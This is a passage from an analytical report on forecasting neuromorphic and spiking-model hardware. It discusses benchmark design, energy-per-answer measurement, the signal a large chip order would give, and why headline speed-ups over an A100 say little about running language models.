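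To test this, researchers could pretrain a spiking model and a transformer to the same loss and then give both the same reinforcement learning on math or programming problems. The spiking model would pass if its score rose at least 90% as much as the transformer's. For long texts, Verma separately measures how well a model finds a fact, combines many facts and keeps track of changes, because text length affects each ability differently. A spiking model could easily pass one of these tests and fail the others.

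Small details of the setup can hide the difference being measured. One model in Verma's tests scored 0.08% on GSM8K when it could write only eight tokens and 93.18% when it could write 1,024. Verma also cites Pape and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points when they changed only the software that ran it. A gap of a few points between a GPU and a neuromorphic chip could therefore come from the software. Energy per correct answer would also be a better measure than energy per token, since one model may need much longer reasoning than the other.

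Forecasters could put more trust in loss-based curves if spiking models kept up with conventional ones. If spiking models fell well behind, forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance that neuromorphic hardware becomes dominant, even if the spiking penalty kept shrinking.

### A large order

A leading lab or cloud company can test a chip on its own models and users, but outsiders rarely see the results. A large order would be a sign that the results were good. An order of $1 billion would be almost twice the forecast for the whole neuromorphic chip market in 2026, but only about nine days of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing. That would be too large for a pilot project but still realistic.

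Investments, research partnerships and letters of intent shouldn't count, because they let a large company keep its options open at little expense. The buyer's use of the chips would also matter. If a cloud company bought analog chips to run ordinary transformers, the forecast for inference should rise a lot, but the forecast for spiking models should hardly change. The lack of an order is weak evidence until a suitable product is available to buy.

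### Announcements that should change little

New records for neuron counts or peak operations per watt should change the assessment only slightly. Hala Point's neuron count was a poor guide to the size of language model it could hold, and its top speed probably included many skipped operations.

Speed-ups on one favorable task get the most attention. In July 2026, researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a chip in *Science* that reconstructs the folded surface of the brain from scans. Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that the chip ran at 50 to 478 times the speed of an A100, a GPU from 2020. The chip solves equations that describe how a system changes over time, taking many small steps and checking the error at each one. GPUs are badly suited to this because each step has to wait for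 the one before it.

The comparison with other specialized chips is more informative. According to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), the new chip was 3.8 to 36 times as fast as those chips and used 12 to 25 times less power. That result is impressive for medical imaging and should slightly raise forecasts for specialized in-memory chips. But the chip's arrays cover only 0.28 square millimeters and the task has little in common with running a large transformer, so the result shouldn't change a forecast about language models.

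Similar headlines appear regularly. Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) is about a different chip, and the factor of 1,000 depends on future improvements. A press report on Tsinghua University's website describes a chip that performed 4.6 quadrillion operations per second in a laboratory test, 3,000 times as many as an A100. If both numbers come from the same test, the A100 was performing about 1.5 trillion operations per second, or half a percent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

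Spiking models that get most of their ability from a pretrained conventional model provide little evidence about training. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter spiking model improved by about 3 points when it trained on 25 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, but it learned by imitating a conventional model. A converted model is acceptable evidence about inference, though. If it matched a transformer's loss and used a third of the energy on a real chip, it would pass the energy test regardless of how its developers had trained it.
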